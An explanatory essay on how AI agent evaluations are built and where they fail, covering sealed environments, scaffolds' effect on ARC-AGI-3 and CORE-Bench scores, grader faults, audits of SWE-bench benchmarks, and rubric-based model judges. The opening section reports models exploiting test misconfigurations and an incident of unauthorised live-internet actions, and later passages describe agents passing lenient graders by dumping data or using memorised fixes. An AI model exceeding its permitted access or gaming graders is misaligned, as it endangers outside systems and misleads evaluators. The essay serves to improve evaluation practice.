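In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its automated review of recent internal tests also turned up various other misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to take several precautions:

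- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often starts looking for other ways to finish it.
- Write network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the runs as they happen and stop any that go out of bounds.

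The advice about solvable tasks gives evaluators another reason to run a reference solution. A broken task wastes a trial, and if the environment isn't sealed off from real systems, it can also push the agent towards them.

These checks wouldn't cover every case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after evaluators had deliberately given it access for a test. When a test needs a live connection, evaluators have to rely on clear limits and monitoring that can stop a run.

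The shop faces its own version of this risk if the test copy of the refund tool still has the password to the live payment system. Two hundred successful trials of the kettle task would send out $16,000 in real money, and resetting the database wouldn't bring it back. The shop should give the test tool a password that can't move real money, and run one dummy refund while someone watches the live accounts.

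### One model, two scaffolds

The scaffold can change a score even more than the environment does. A clear example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. (Both are scaffolds, in the vocabulary used here.)

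The scaffolds differ in the information they preserve for the model. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation when it gets too long.

The two headline figures also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The gap remains large when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and at high effort it scores 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scores 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

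OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports scores only for both changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

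Readers who ignore the scaffold can easily overestimate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still large, but it is 37 points smaller than the reports suggested.

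### Where CORE-Bench's missing points went

A scaffold and a faulty grader can both distort the same score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixes to the grading and tasks and to a less constrained scaffold, but does not say how much each contributed.

The post from the leaderboard's team lets us roughly separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of later corrections to the grading and tasks. The team had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model. When Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, the score rose to 78% with the grading unchanged. The team then checked the agent's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them correct, and removed the task with the dead link, which raised the score to 95%.

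So the scaffold accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the repairs for the other 17. The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard fit a set of 45 tasks, so removing one failed task adds less than 2 points. Nearly all of the 17 must therefore come from regrading. The scaffold's true effect could be smaller than 36 points, because the faulty grader may also have rejected correct answers from Opus 4.5 in the old scaffold, and the leaderboard gives no hand-checked score for that combination.

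The grader's faults mattered less when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents reached more of the affected tasks, and some solved them correctly in ways the grader didn't accept.

Claude Code didn't help every model. Here are the scores of four Claude models in each scaffold, before the grading repairs:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
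| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 comes first in one column and last in the other. Each figure is from a single run, so Opus 4.1's drop of only four tasks could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of sixteen almost certainly isn't. The team doesn't know the cause, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and now hinder stronger ones.

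A scaffold can also change how far a larger model outscores a smaller one. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds. With Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, the full model scored 50.5% and the smallest 37.4%. With OpenAI's own Codex, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%. A company that saw only the Terminus-2 scores might pay for the full model, but the Codex scores might persuade it that the smallest was good enough.

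### Should every model get the same scaffold?

ARC Prize argues for a shared scaffold because a minimal one, which favours no provider, gives a like-for-like comparison. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The CORE-Bench team had a similar motive, because most models are never compared in the same environment with the same scaffold.

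Testing models in the same scaffold also keeps the shop from crediting a model for what its scaffold does. The shop could write a scaffold that refuses to call the refund tool until the identity check has succeeded. Even a careless model would then pass that part of the kettle task. If the shop compared that model with a careful one in a scaffold without the rule, the two would appear equally careful on that part.

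The main objection is that the same scaffold can suit one model much better than another. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and that its own products work that way. A scaffold that discards the reasoning tests the model in a condition most of its users will never encounter. The CORE-Bench team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, but says the Opus 4.5 result may mean this assumption no longer holds. It is now considering looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

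When each model uses its best scaffold, the comparison partly measures how well the model and scaffold were tuned to work together. Developers have an advantage over outsiders here because they can train a model to fit their own scaffold. Evaluators may also be unable to see some of what the scaffold does. ARC Prize, for instance, can't read the reasoning that its Provider Adapter preserves for Astra.

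The developer's setup does not always produce the higher score. CAIS got 56.7% from Claude Opus 4.6 with the plain command-line scaffold, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

ARC Prize has decided to publish both results with clear labels, which seems the best policy for a public benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent software. If an evaluator can afford only one run, the choice of scaffold should depend on the claim the result is meant to support. A shared scaffold is reasonable for comparing models under fixed conditions, but it is a poor basis for saying that a model can't do something. Opus 4.5's 42% on CORE-Bench, for example, was not its limit. A government that wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore try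 several scaffolds and put real effort into improving them.

The shop has an easier decision, because it will deploy one particular agent and should test that one. If it plans to keep its current scaffold, it can run each candidate model in that scaffold and compare the scores directly. If it is willing to switch scaffolds, it should allow the same number of days to tune each model's scaffold, using practice tasks that don't count towards the result.

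## How does a grader decide, and how often is it wrong?

Even with a sound task and a clean environment, the score depends on what the grader looks at. Suppose the shop has four trials of the kettle task and has worked out the right verdict on each by hand. In the trial with the unusual order, the agent checks the customer's identity before it looks up her order, and the shop had expected the reverse. In the trial with no refund, the agent checks her identity, never calls the refund tool, and tells her that her $80 refund is done. Here is how four simple graders would mark them:

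| Grader | Proper refund | Proper refund, unusual order | Right refund, identity check skipped | No refund, but the agent claims one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct verdict* | *Pass* | *Pass* | *Fail* | *Fail* |
| Final message contains "refund" and "$80" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Database shows one $80 refund on order 1042 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Tool calls match the expected sequence exactly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
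| No refund before a successful identity check | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

None of these graders gets all four trials right on its own, but the database check and the identity rule do if a trial has to pass both.

Much of the evidence about how such graders fail comes from Zhu and colleagues. They started with 78 benchmarks that had won academic awards or that large AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and narrowed them to 17 agent benchmarks. They scored ten of those against a checklist and ran experiments to measure the faults they found.

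### Matching text

A text matcher compares the agent's answer with a stored one. It either requires the whole answer to match or looks for the stored answer inside a longer reply. It is fast and cheap to run, and it always gives the same result for the same text, so it works well for questions with one short answer.

A string-matching grader checks only the wording, so it can't distinguish a true claim from a false one, and it can reject a good answer written in the wrong form. An agent that refunds the kettle and writes "your money is on its way" would fail a search for "refund", while "I'm unable to refund the $80" would pass. Anthropic gives a numerical example from CORE-Bench, where the grader required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

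A grader that searches for the answer inside a longer reply can also pass an agent that lists every possible answer. In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks accept any reply that contains a certain piece of text from the database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these by printing the entire database. They found a milder version of the problem in WebArena, where the matcher ignores irrelevant extra text. Together with a model judge that accepted empty replies, this inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

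### Running tests

When the agent produces code, the grader can run it. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's change to the project, runs tests that failed before the real fix and should now pass, and then runs tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

The kettle task gives a tester no code to run, but a tester would have some if the shop asked a programming agent to write the refund tool itself. The tests might check that the tool pays an $80 refund and refuses a $150 one. They would miss a tool that refuses a refund of exactly $100, or refunds the same order twice, because tests only show what happens on the inputs somebody chose.

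KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, uses fuzz testing, which means it runs each new program on random inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted program. The benchmark varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so programs that would break on other shapes passed. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an AI system had written and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Random numbers can also fail to expose errors. If a program should turn every negative number into zero and leave the rest unchanged, a test with only negative numbers will pass a program that always returns zero.

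Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in which the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A correct solution that names the function differently crashes the tests before they check anything. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

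The software that runs the tests has its own bugs. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents sometimes correctly updated a sample file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The grader then couldn't install its tests and recorded a failure. Dan and colleagues found that this had caused 44 failed runs across two models. They also discarded 16 tasks in which the grader required a whole file of tests to pass, so that one unrelated or unreliable test could cause a correct solution to fail.

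### Checking the final state

A state check inspects what the agent changed, regardless of what it wrote. In the kettle example, it compares the shop's database after the trial with the state the shop wanted.

Whoever writes a check of the final state has to think of every acceptable final state and every kind of damage. If the check reads only the orders table, it will pass an agent that refunds the kettle but also overwrites the customer's address. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders also check parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change.

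A state check can also test for a sign of success instead of success itself. Zhu and several of his co-authors had made this mistake in CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of attacks on websites. In one type of attack, the attacker slips a "sleep" command into a database query and learns the answer from how long the website takes to reply. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, which appears there whether or not the command ran. This overstated performance by 32.5 points.

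State checks also go out of date when they depend on something outside the evaluator's control. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, some graders checked for particular elements in the code of live web pages. When those pages changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues say that this understated one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. I read that figure as an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, so the agent would have had to solve every broken task to gain that much.

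### Checking the path

A path check uses the trace, or a log of tool calls, to evaluate how the agent reached its result. It might require certain calls, forbid others, or limit the number of steps.

The main argument for grading only the outcome is that it is fairer to the agent. According to Anthropic, evaluators often want to check for particular tool calls in a particular order, but such checks make tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches the evaluators didn't expect. The exact-sequence grader in the table fails a good refund for this reason. It would also fail every trial if the shop renamed its lookup tool.

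Traces are also easier to fake than the state of the environment. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes graders automatically. These graders settle whatever they can by comparing the environment before and after the trial, and consult the trace only for what the environment can't show.

But some requirements concern the path. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company whose refund policy requires the agent to get confirmation before the refund and report back afterwards, which may apply even if the task never says so. A shop that graded only the outcome would give full marks to an agent that pays $80 to anyone who asks. When the customer is honest, this agent gets the same result as one that follows the policy, so the shop would discover the problem only when a dishonest customer asked for a refund. Path checks also help with partial credit. Anthropic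 suggests that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, should score higher than one that fails immediately.

I think the shop should grade the outcome by default and add a path check only for rules it would enforce on its human staff. "No refund before a successful identity check" is such a rule, and it leaves the agent free to do everything else in any order. Better still, the identity tool could record each successful check and its time in the database, so the grader could check whether the agent followed the rule from the final state, without needing the agent's account.

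Programming benchmarks are moving in a similar direction. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) has one test for whether the agent fixed the bug and another for whether it respected a stated engineering constraint. Each task also includes an example fix that passes the bug test but breaks the constraint, which shows that the second test can catch a failure the first one misses.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer can handle steps taken in an unexpected order, a polite refusal or an answer in the wrong form. But human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers can judge only what they see. A reviewer who reads the conversation without checking the database would pass an agent that said it had issued a refund but hadn't.

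Reviewers can be inconsistent too. METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review 47 human-written changes that those projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68%. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. Still, the maintainers rated about 85% of the changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were matters of taste. The shop would probably see similar inconsistency if two supervisors, or a model judge, marked the tone of a hundred refund messages.

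### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these graders depend on someone having worked out what a correct result looks like. Software testers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) describes programs that have no usable oracle. Some are written to find an answer that nobody has, so there is nothing to compare their output with. Others produce more output than anyone could check. In both cases, deciding whether the output is correct can be as hard as producing it, which is known as the oracle problem.

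One remedy Weyuker discussed was a pseudo-oracle, a second program that someone else writes to the same specification. If the two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. Matching outputs may both be right, or both programmers may have misread the specification in the same way.

The kettle task mostly avoids the problem because the shop wrote the case and knows the answer. So do tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as guessing the password to a locked file. Bug fixes are harder to grade because most bugs can be fixed correctly in many ways, and SWE-bench checks every solution with the tests that came with one programmer's fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to check one change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

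The same problem appears when evaluators ask a language model to write the grader. Zhang and colleagues had the same model write graders using eight different scaffolds, then compared the graders' verdicts with official verdicts that the team had already checked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, seven ordinary scaffolds scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and Veritas, the team's own scaffold, scored 0.79. Veritas scored only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, which the team hadn't used to design it. The low scores partly reflect graders that the model never finished. The finished graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work, as one would expect of graders written around a single solution.

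### What a few errors do to a score

If we know a grader's rates of false passes and false fails, we can work out the score it will report:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

The first part counts the solved trials that the grader accepts, and the second counts the unsolved trials that it accepts. If the shop's grader fails 10% of correct refunds and passes 5% of incorrect ones, an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time will score 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56%. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time will score 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 81.5%.

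The better agent is 30 points ahead but appears only 25.5 points ahead. A solved trial has a 90% chance of passing and an unsolved one has a 5% chance, so solving one more trial raises the expected number of passes by 0.85 instead of 1. The grader multiplies every gap between agents by 0.85, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. An agent that solved every trial would score 90% on average, and one that solved none would score 5%.

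Wrong rejections also make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. At a true success rate of 60%, the grader reports an average of 44 failures per 100 trials, and 6 of those are correct refunds that it wrongly rejected. At 90%, it reports 18.5 failures per 100 trials, and 9 of those, nearly half, are wrong rejections. False passes are a bigger problem with weak agents. If an agent truly succeeds 10% of the time, a third of its recorded passes are false.

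So far the grader's error rates have been the same for both agents, which keeps the agents in the right order. If the rates differ, the worse agent can score higher. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the tasks, using unusual methods, and the grader rejects 15% of its correct solutions. Another solves 76%, using the methods the grader's author expected, and the grader rejects only 5% of its correct solutions. If the grader also passes 5% of each agent's incorrect solutions, the better agent scores 69% and the worse one 73.4%.

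A model that saw a benchmark's solutions in training may know that a function should be called `get_annotation`, even though the task doesn't give the name. OpenAI found evidence that such models do better on underspecified tasks, so strict tests can favour the model that has seen more of the answers.

Running more trials won't help if the task is faulty. A grader that rejects every pending refund will do so in all twenty of twenty trials, and the shop will become more confident in the wrong number.

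The shop could instead measure its grader on attempts whose correct verdict it already knows. Zhang and colleagues did this with four kinds of attempt: a known solution, doing nothing, the solution stopped partway, and the solution with one output file corrupted. But a small check leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the grader rejects 2 out of 20 correct refunds, the best estimate of its false-fail rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. Assuming 5% false passes, a reported score of 70% would be consistent with a true success rate from 69% to 100%. It is usually more useful to find out why the grader rejected those two refunds and fix the problem.

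### OpenAI's two audits

The formula predicts that people will notice a benchmark's false fails once agents become good enough, and this happened with SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks as a more reliable version of the original. To produce it, experts reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people assigned to each. By early 2026, improvement in the best scores had slowed sharply, with a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

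It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among only the 138 that OpenAI picked because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and broken tasks are bound to be common in a group like that. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI had been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%. The full share of faulty tasks could be higher than 16%, because o3 would have passed tasks with overly lenient tests, and the audit left those out.

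If all 82 tasks reject correct solutions, an agent that fixes every bug but never guesses an unstated detail would score about 84%. A score well above that would need another explanation, such as lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. An automatic filter checked all 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of "~30%" lies between the two. The true figure would be higher than these reviews suggest if the filter missed any broken tasks, because the audit didn't examine the other 445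 any further.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

The 30% can't go into the formula as a false-fail rate, because "broken" here covers both kinds of error. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets wrong solutions pass. The best models had also reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. Some models may have guessed the missing details, and others had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

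OpenAI had some stake in the result, because its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on the version of the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, against 64 to 84 on the firm's other tests. But the benchmark's developers have since broadly confirmed the problem. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is more than twice OpenAI's figure, but it counts every task they changed. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, often just to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests. They removed 89 tasks, which is a better guide to how many were beyond repair.

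They also decided never to change a hidden test to suit an instruction, because they thought a weaker test would measure something else. They rewrote faulty instructions and usually dropped tasks with faulty tests.

### Passing the tests and being good enough

Audits of the tasks that models fail reveal little about false passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier studies of false passes. One checked 251 solutions from a GPT-4 agent by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The other studied three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that, on average, 7.8% of passing solutions were wrong. Even rates like these can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that inadequate tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

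METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes from five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

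That is after an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' lower acceptance rates from 35 points to 24. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. If the maintainers recognised some of the human changes, which their projects had already accepted, the adjustment is too small.

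"Half" is not a false-pass rate in the usual sense, because the maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the bug or breaking something else, and others for untidy code or ignoring the project's conventions. SWE-bench was never presented as a test of tidiness. An untidy fix is a correct pass if the criterion is that the bug is gone, but a false pass if the criterion is that the maintainers would accept the change. The shop would face the same choice of criterion with an agent that refunds the right amount but is rude to the customer.

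METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution in only one task. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but it comes from a very different group of failures. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's failures came from a mix of models, some of them much weaker than the best, and weaker models usually fail because their code is wrong. With only 27 tasks, METR's true rate could also be as high as 19%.

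The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting would probably resolve many of the complaints.

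## What is a rubric, and how far can judgements made with one be trusted?

The shop's rubric covers what the database can't show, such as whether the agent was patient with the customer. It is separate from the grader, the person or model that applies it. A tired supervisor can misapply a good rubric, and even a careful supervisor's marks will be misleading if the rubric rewards the wrong things.

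Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did, largely so that two examiners would give the same essay roughly the same mark. AI evaluators sometimes use them almost the same way. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), people and language models marked answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams against the same pass-or-fail criteria.

### Turning criteria into a score

With a *holistic* rubric, the grader gives one overall mark, usually guided by a description of each level. The shop might give 5 to a message that leaves the customer with no questions, and 3 to one that is accurate but doesn't mention when the money will arrive. An *itemised* rubric splits the judgement into separate questions. Some rubrics mix the two. *ClawTrack* (2026) has graders score four aspects of an agent's work on five levels, and describes the behaviour expected at each level.

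If every item is pass or fail, the usual score is a weighted average:

score = total weight of the items passed ÷ total weight of all items

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write research reports, scores each task with this formula and then averages the task scores, so a task with many items counts no more than a task with few. A rubric can also have required items, where the agent fails the whole attempt if it misses one, and penalties, which subtract points for things it should not have done. The rubrics in *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, have 38 to 49 criteria per task, typically including three penalties.

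Suppose two agents both refund the kettle correctly. One closes with a brisk message: "$80 refunded. Please allow five working days." The other's message is warmer but promises a free replacement, which the policy doesn't allow: "I'm so sorry about your kettle! I've refunded your $80, which should arrive within five working days. You can throw the old one away, and I'm sending you a new one for free."

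| Item | Brisk message | Warm message | Weight if accuracy comes first | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the $80 has been refunded | Pass | Pass | 30 | 20 |
| Promises nothing the policy forbids | Pass | Fail | 40 | 20 |
| Says when the money will arrive | Pass | Pass | 10 | 20 |
| Apologises for the broken kettle | Fail | Pass | 10 | 20 |
| Says what to do with the old kettle | Fail | Pass | 10 | 20 |

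The brisk message wins by 80 to 60 if the weights favour accuracy, but the warm message wins by the same score if all items have equal weight. Both messages pass the items on the amount and the arrival date, so those items can't affect which message wins. The brisk message wins only if the item on promises has more weight than the items on the apology and the old kettle combined.

With equal weights and a pass mark of 70, the warm message also passes, even though the agent promised a kettle that the shop never agreed to give away. A penalty may not fix this. If the shop takes the item on promises out of the average and deducts 40 points for a forbidden promise, the warm message gets 100 − 40 = 60, which is still more than the brisk message's 50 (two of the four remaining items). The shop should instead make the item on promises required, as with the identity check. It should leave the other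 items in the average, or the brisk message would fail because it doesn't apologise.

A rubric's weights are a matter of judgement, since nobody can look up the correct ones. *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of programming agents, gave three groups of criteria weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, based on how much its experts thought each group mattered to users. Other experts might well have chosen differently. The shop can at least recalculate its scores under a few reasonable sets of weights and see whether the same agent still scores highest.

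### PaperBench, from the criteria to the judge

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, uses an unusually detailed rubric. The agent receives a published paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not their code or the rubric. It has to write all the code and a script that reproduces the paper's results. The evaluators then run that script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

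Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each of the 20 papers, and one of that paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree with a statement at the top, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". The engineers divided this statement into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, which concern whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's.

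The judge passes or fails only the smallest requirements. Every larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the top of the tree. Suppose a paper's methods have a weight of 3 and its results a weight of 1. An agent that passes two of four equally weighted items on methods and none on results scores 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 0% = 37.5%.

This agent gets more than a third of the marks without reproducing a single result. Starace and colleagues did this on purpose, so that the score would register partial progress, but it means that a replication score of 37.5% is not the share of findings replicated. The choice of items matters a great deal too. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full rubric and 43.4% in a cheaper version that graded only the code. (These scores are from early 2025 and say little about current agents.)

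Grading one attempt took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers used a model judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt. The judge grades one requirement at a time, using the paper and the most relevant files. To test it, the researchers had people grade attempts at five papers item by item, then compared the judge's grades with the human ones.

They compared the judge with people using *precision* and *recall*. If we count passes, precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed. A judge that passes everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. The o3-mini judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

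The judge did worse than that average on whether the code was correct, with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.94 on whether results matched. This matters because an agent can earn credit on the code items before anything has worked. The judge was also tested on only five papers, and Starace and colleagues say that it is less accurate than an expert and that they hadn't tried to fool it.

### Checking a judge against people

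*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant or booking an appointment. A model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of them using a total of 721 criteria. About half of these concern safety, for example whether the agent kept private information out of an email. To pass a task, the agent must meet every criterion for that task.

Human graders independently marked 290 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear verdict on 278:

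| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 186 | 12 |
| Judge failed it | 16 | 64 |

The judge agreed with people on 250 of the 278 decisions (90%). Its precision on passes is 186/198 (94%), and its recall is 186/202 (92%).

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good. Suppose a supervisor passes 90 of 100 refund messages and a lazy judge passes all 100. They agree 90% of the time, though the judge hasn't read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate:

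kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the lazy judge, chance agreement is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. In ShellBench, the judge passed 71.2% of the items and people passed 72.7%. By chance, they would both pass an item 51.8% of the time and both fail it 7.9% of the time, which adds up to 59.6% after rounding. Kappa is therefore (0.899 − 0.596) ÷ (1 − 0.596) = 0.75.

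Correcting for chance can drastically lower measured agreement. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and an automatic check each decided whether 1,917 answers were supported by the evidence the agent had gathered. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.09. The check approved 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so nearly all of their agreement came from both rejecting most answers.

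How the researchers pick the sample matters as well. Koc and colleagues sampled the judge's passes and fails separately, so fails made up 17% of the safety verdicts in the sample but only 6% in the whole benchmark. People marked 13 of the sampled safety items as fails, and the judge caught 10 of them. If we apply the sample's error rates to 1,000 typical safety items, the judge would catch about 35 real failures and miss about 34, so it would catch only about half. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just three wrongly passed items.

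Evaluators often adjust a judge's instructions until its marks match people's. *Trace2Eval* did this over several rounds. Agreement on the marks used for tuning will overstate how well the judge matches people on new work, because the instructions were adjusted to fit those marks. The final check needs *held-out* human marks, which were not used in the tuning.

A judge should also give the same verdict each time it grades the same answer. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers for evidence of a judge's self-consistency as well as its accuracy. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a judge marked the same 30 answers five times, and the average kappa between rounds was 0.98. Koc and colleagues found that 6 of 40 unchanged submissions received both passes and fails when the judge graded them repeatedly. These results are compatible because *SWE Atlas* compares single criteria, whereas in ShellBench one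 changed criterion can change the verdict on the whole task. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gives every answer the same verdict is perfectly consistent.

Some disagreement arises because the judge has too little evidence to decide. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't make something up. Someone then has to decide how to score an "Unknown". Koc and colleagues count an unresolved run as not passing, which could lower the score of an agent that did nothing wrong. The shop could send such cases to a supervisor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving the grader's input, rubric and decision with each run, which would also make the supervisor's job easier.

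### Judges that favour their own work

In *WorldBench* (2026), three model judges were each a little more lenient than people but ranked the agents in the same order. A judge that favours particular agents is more likely to distort a ranking than one that is lenient with all of them.

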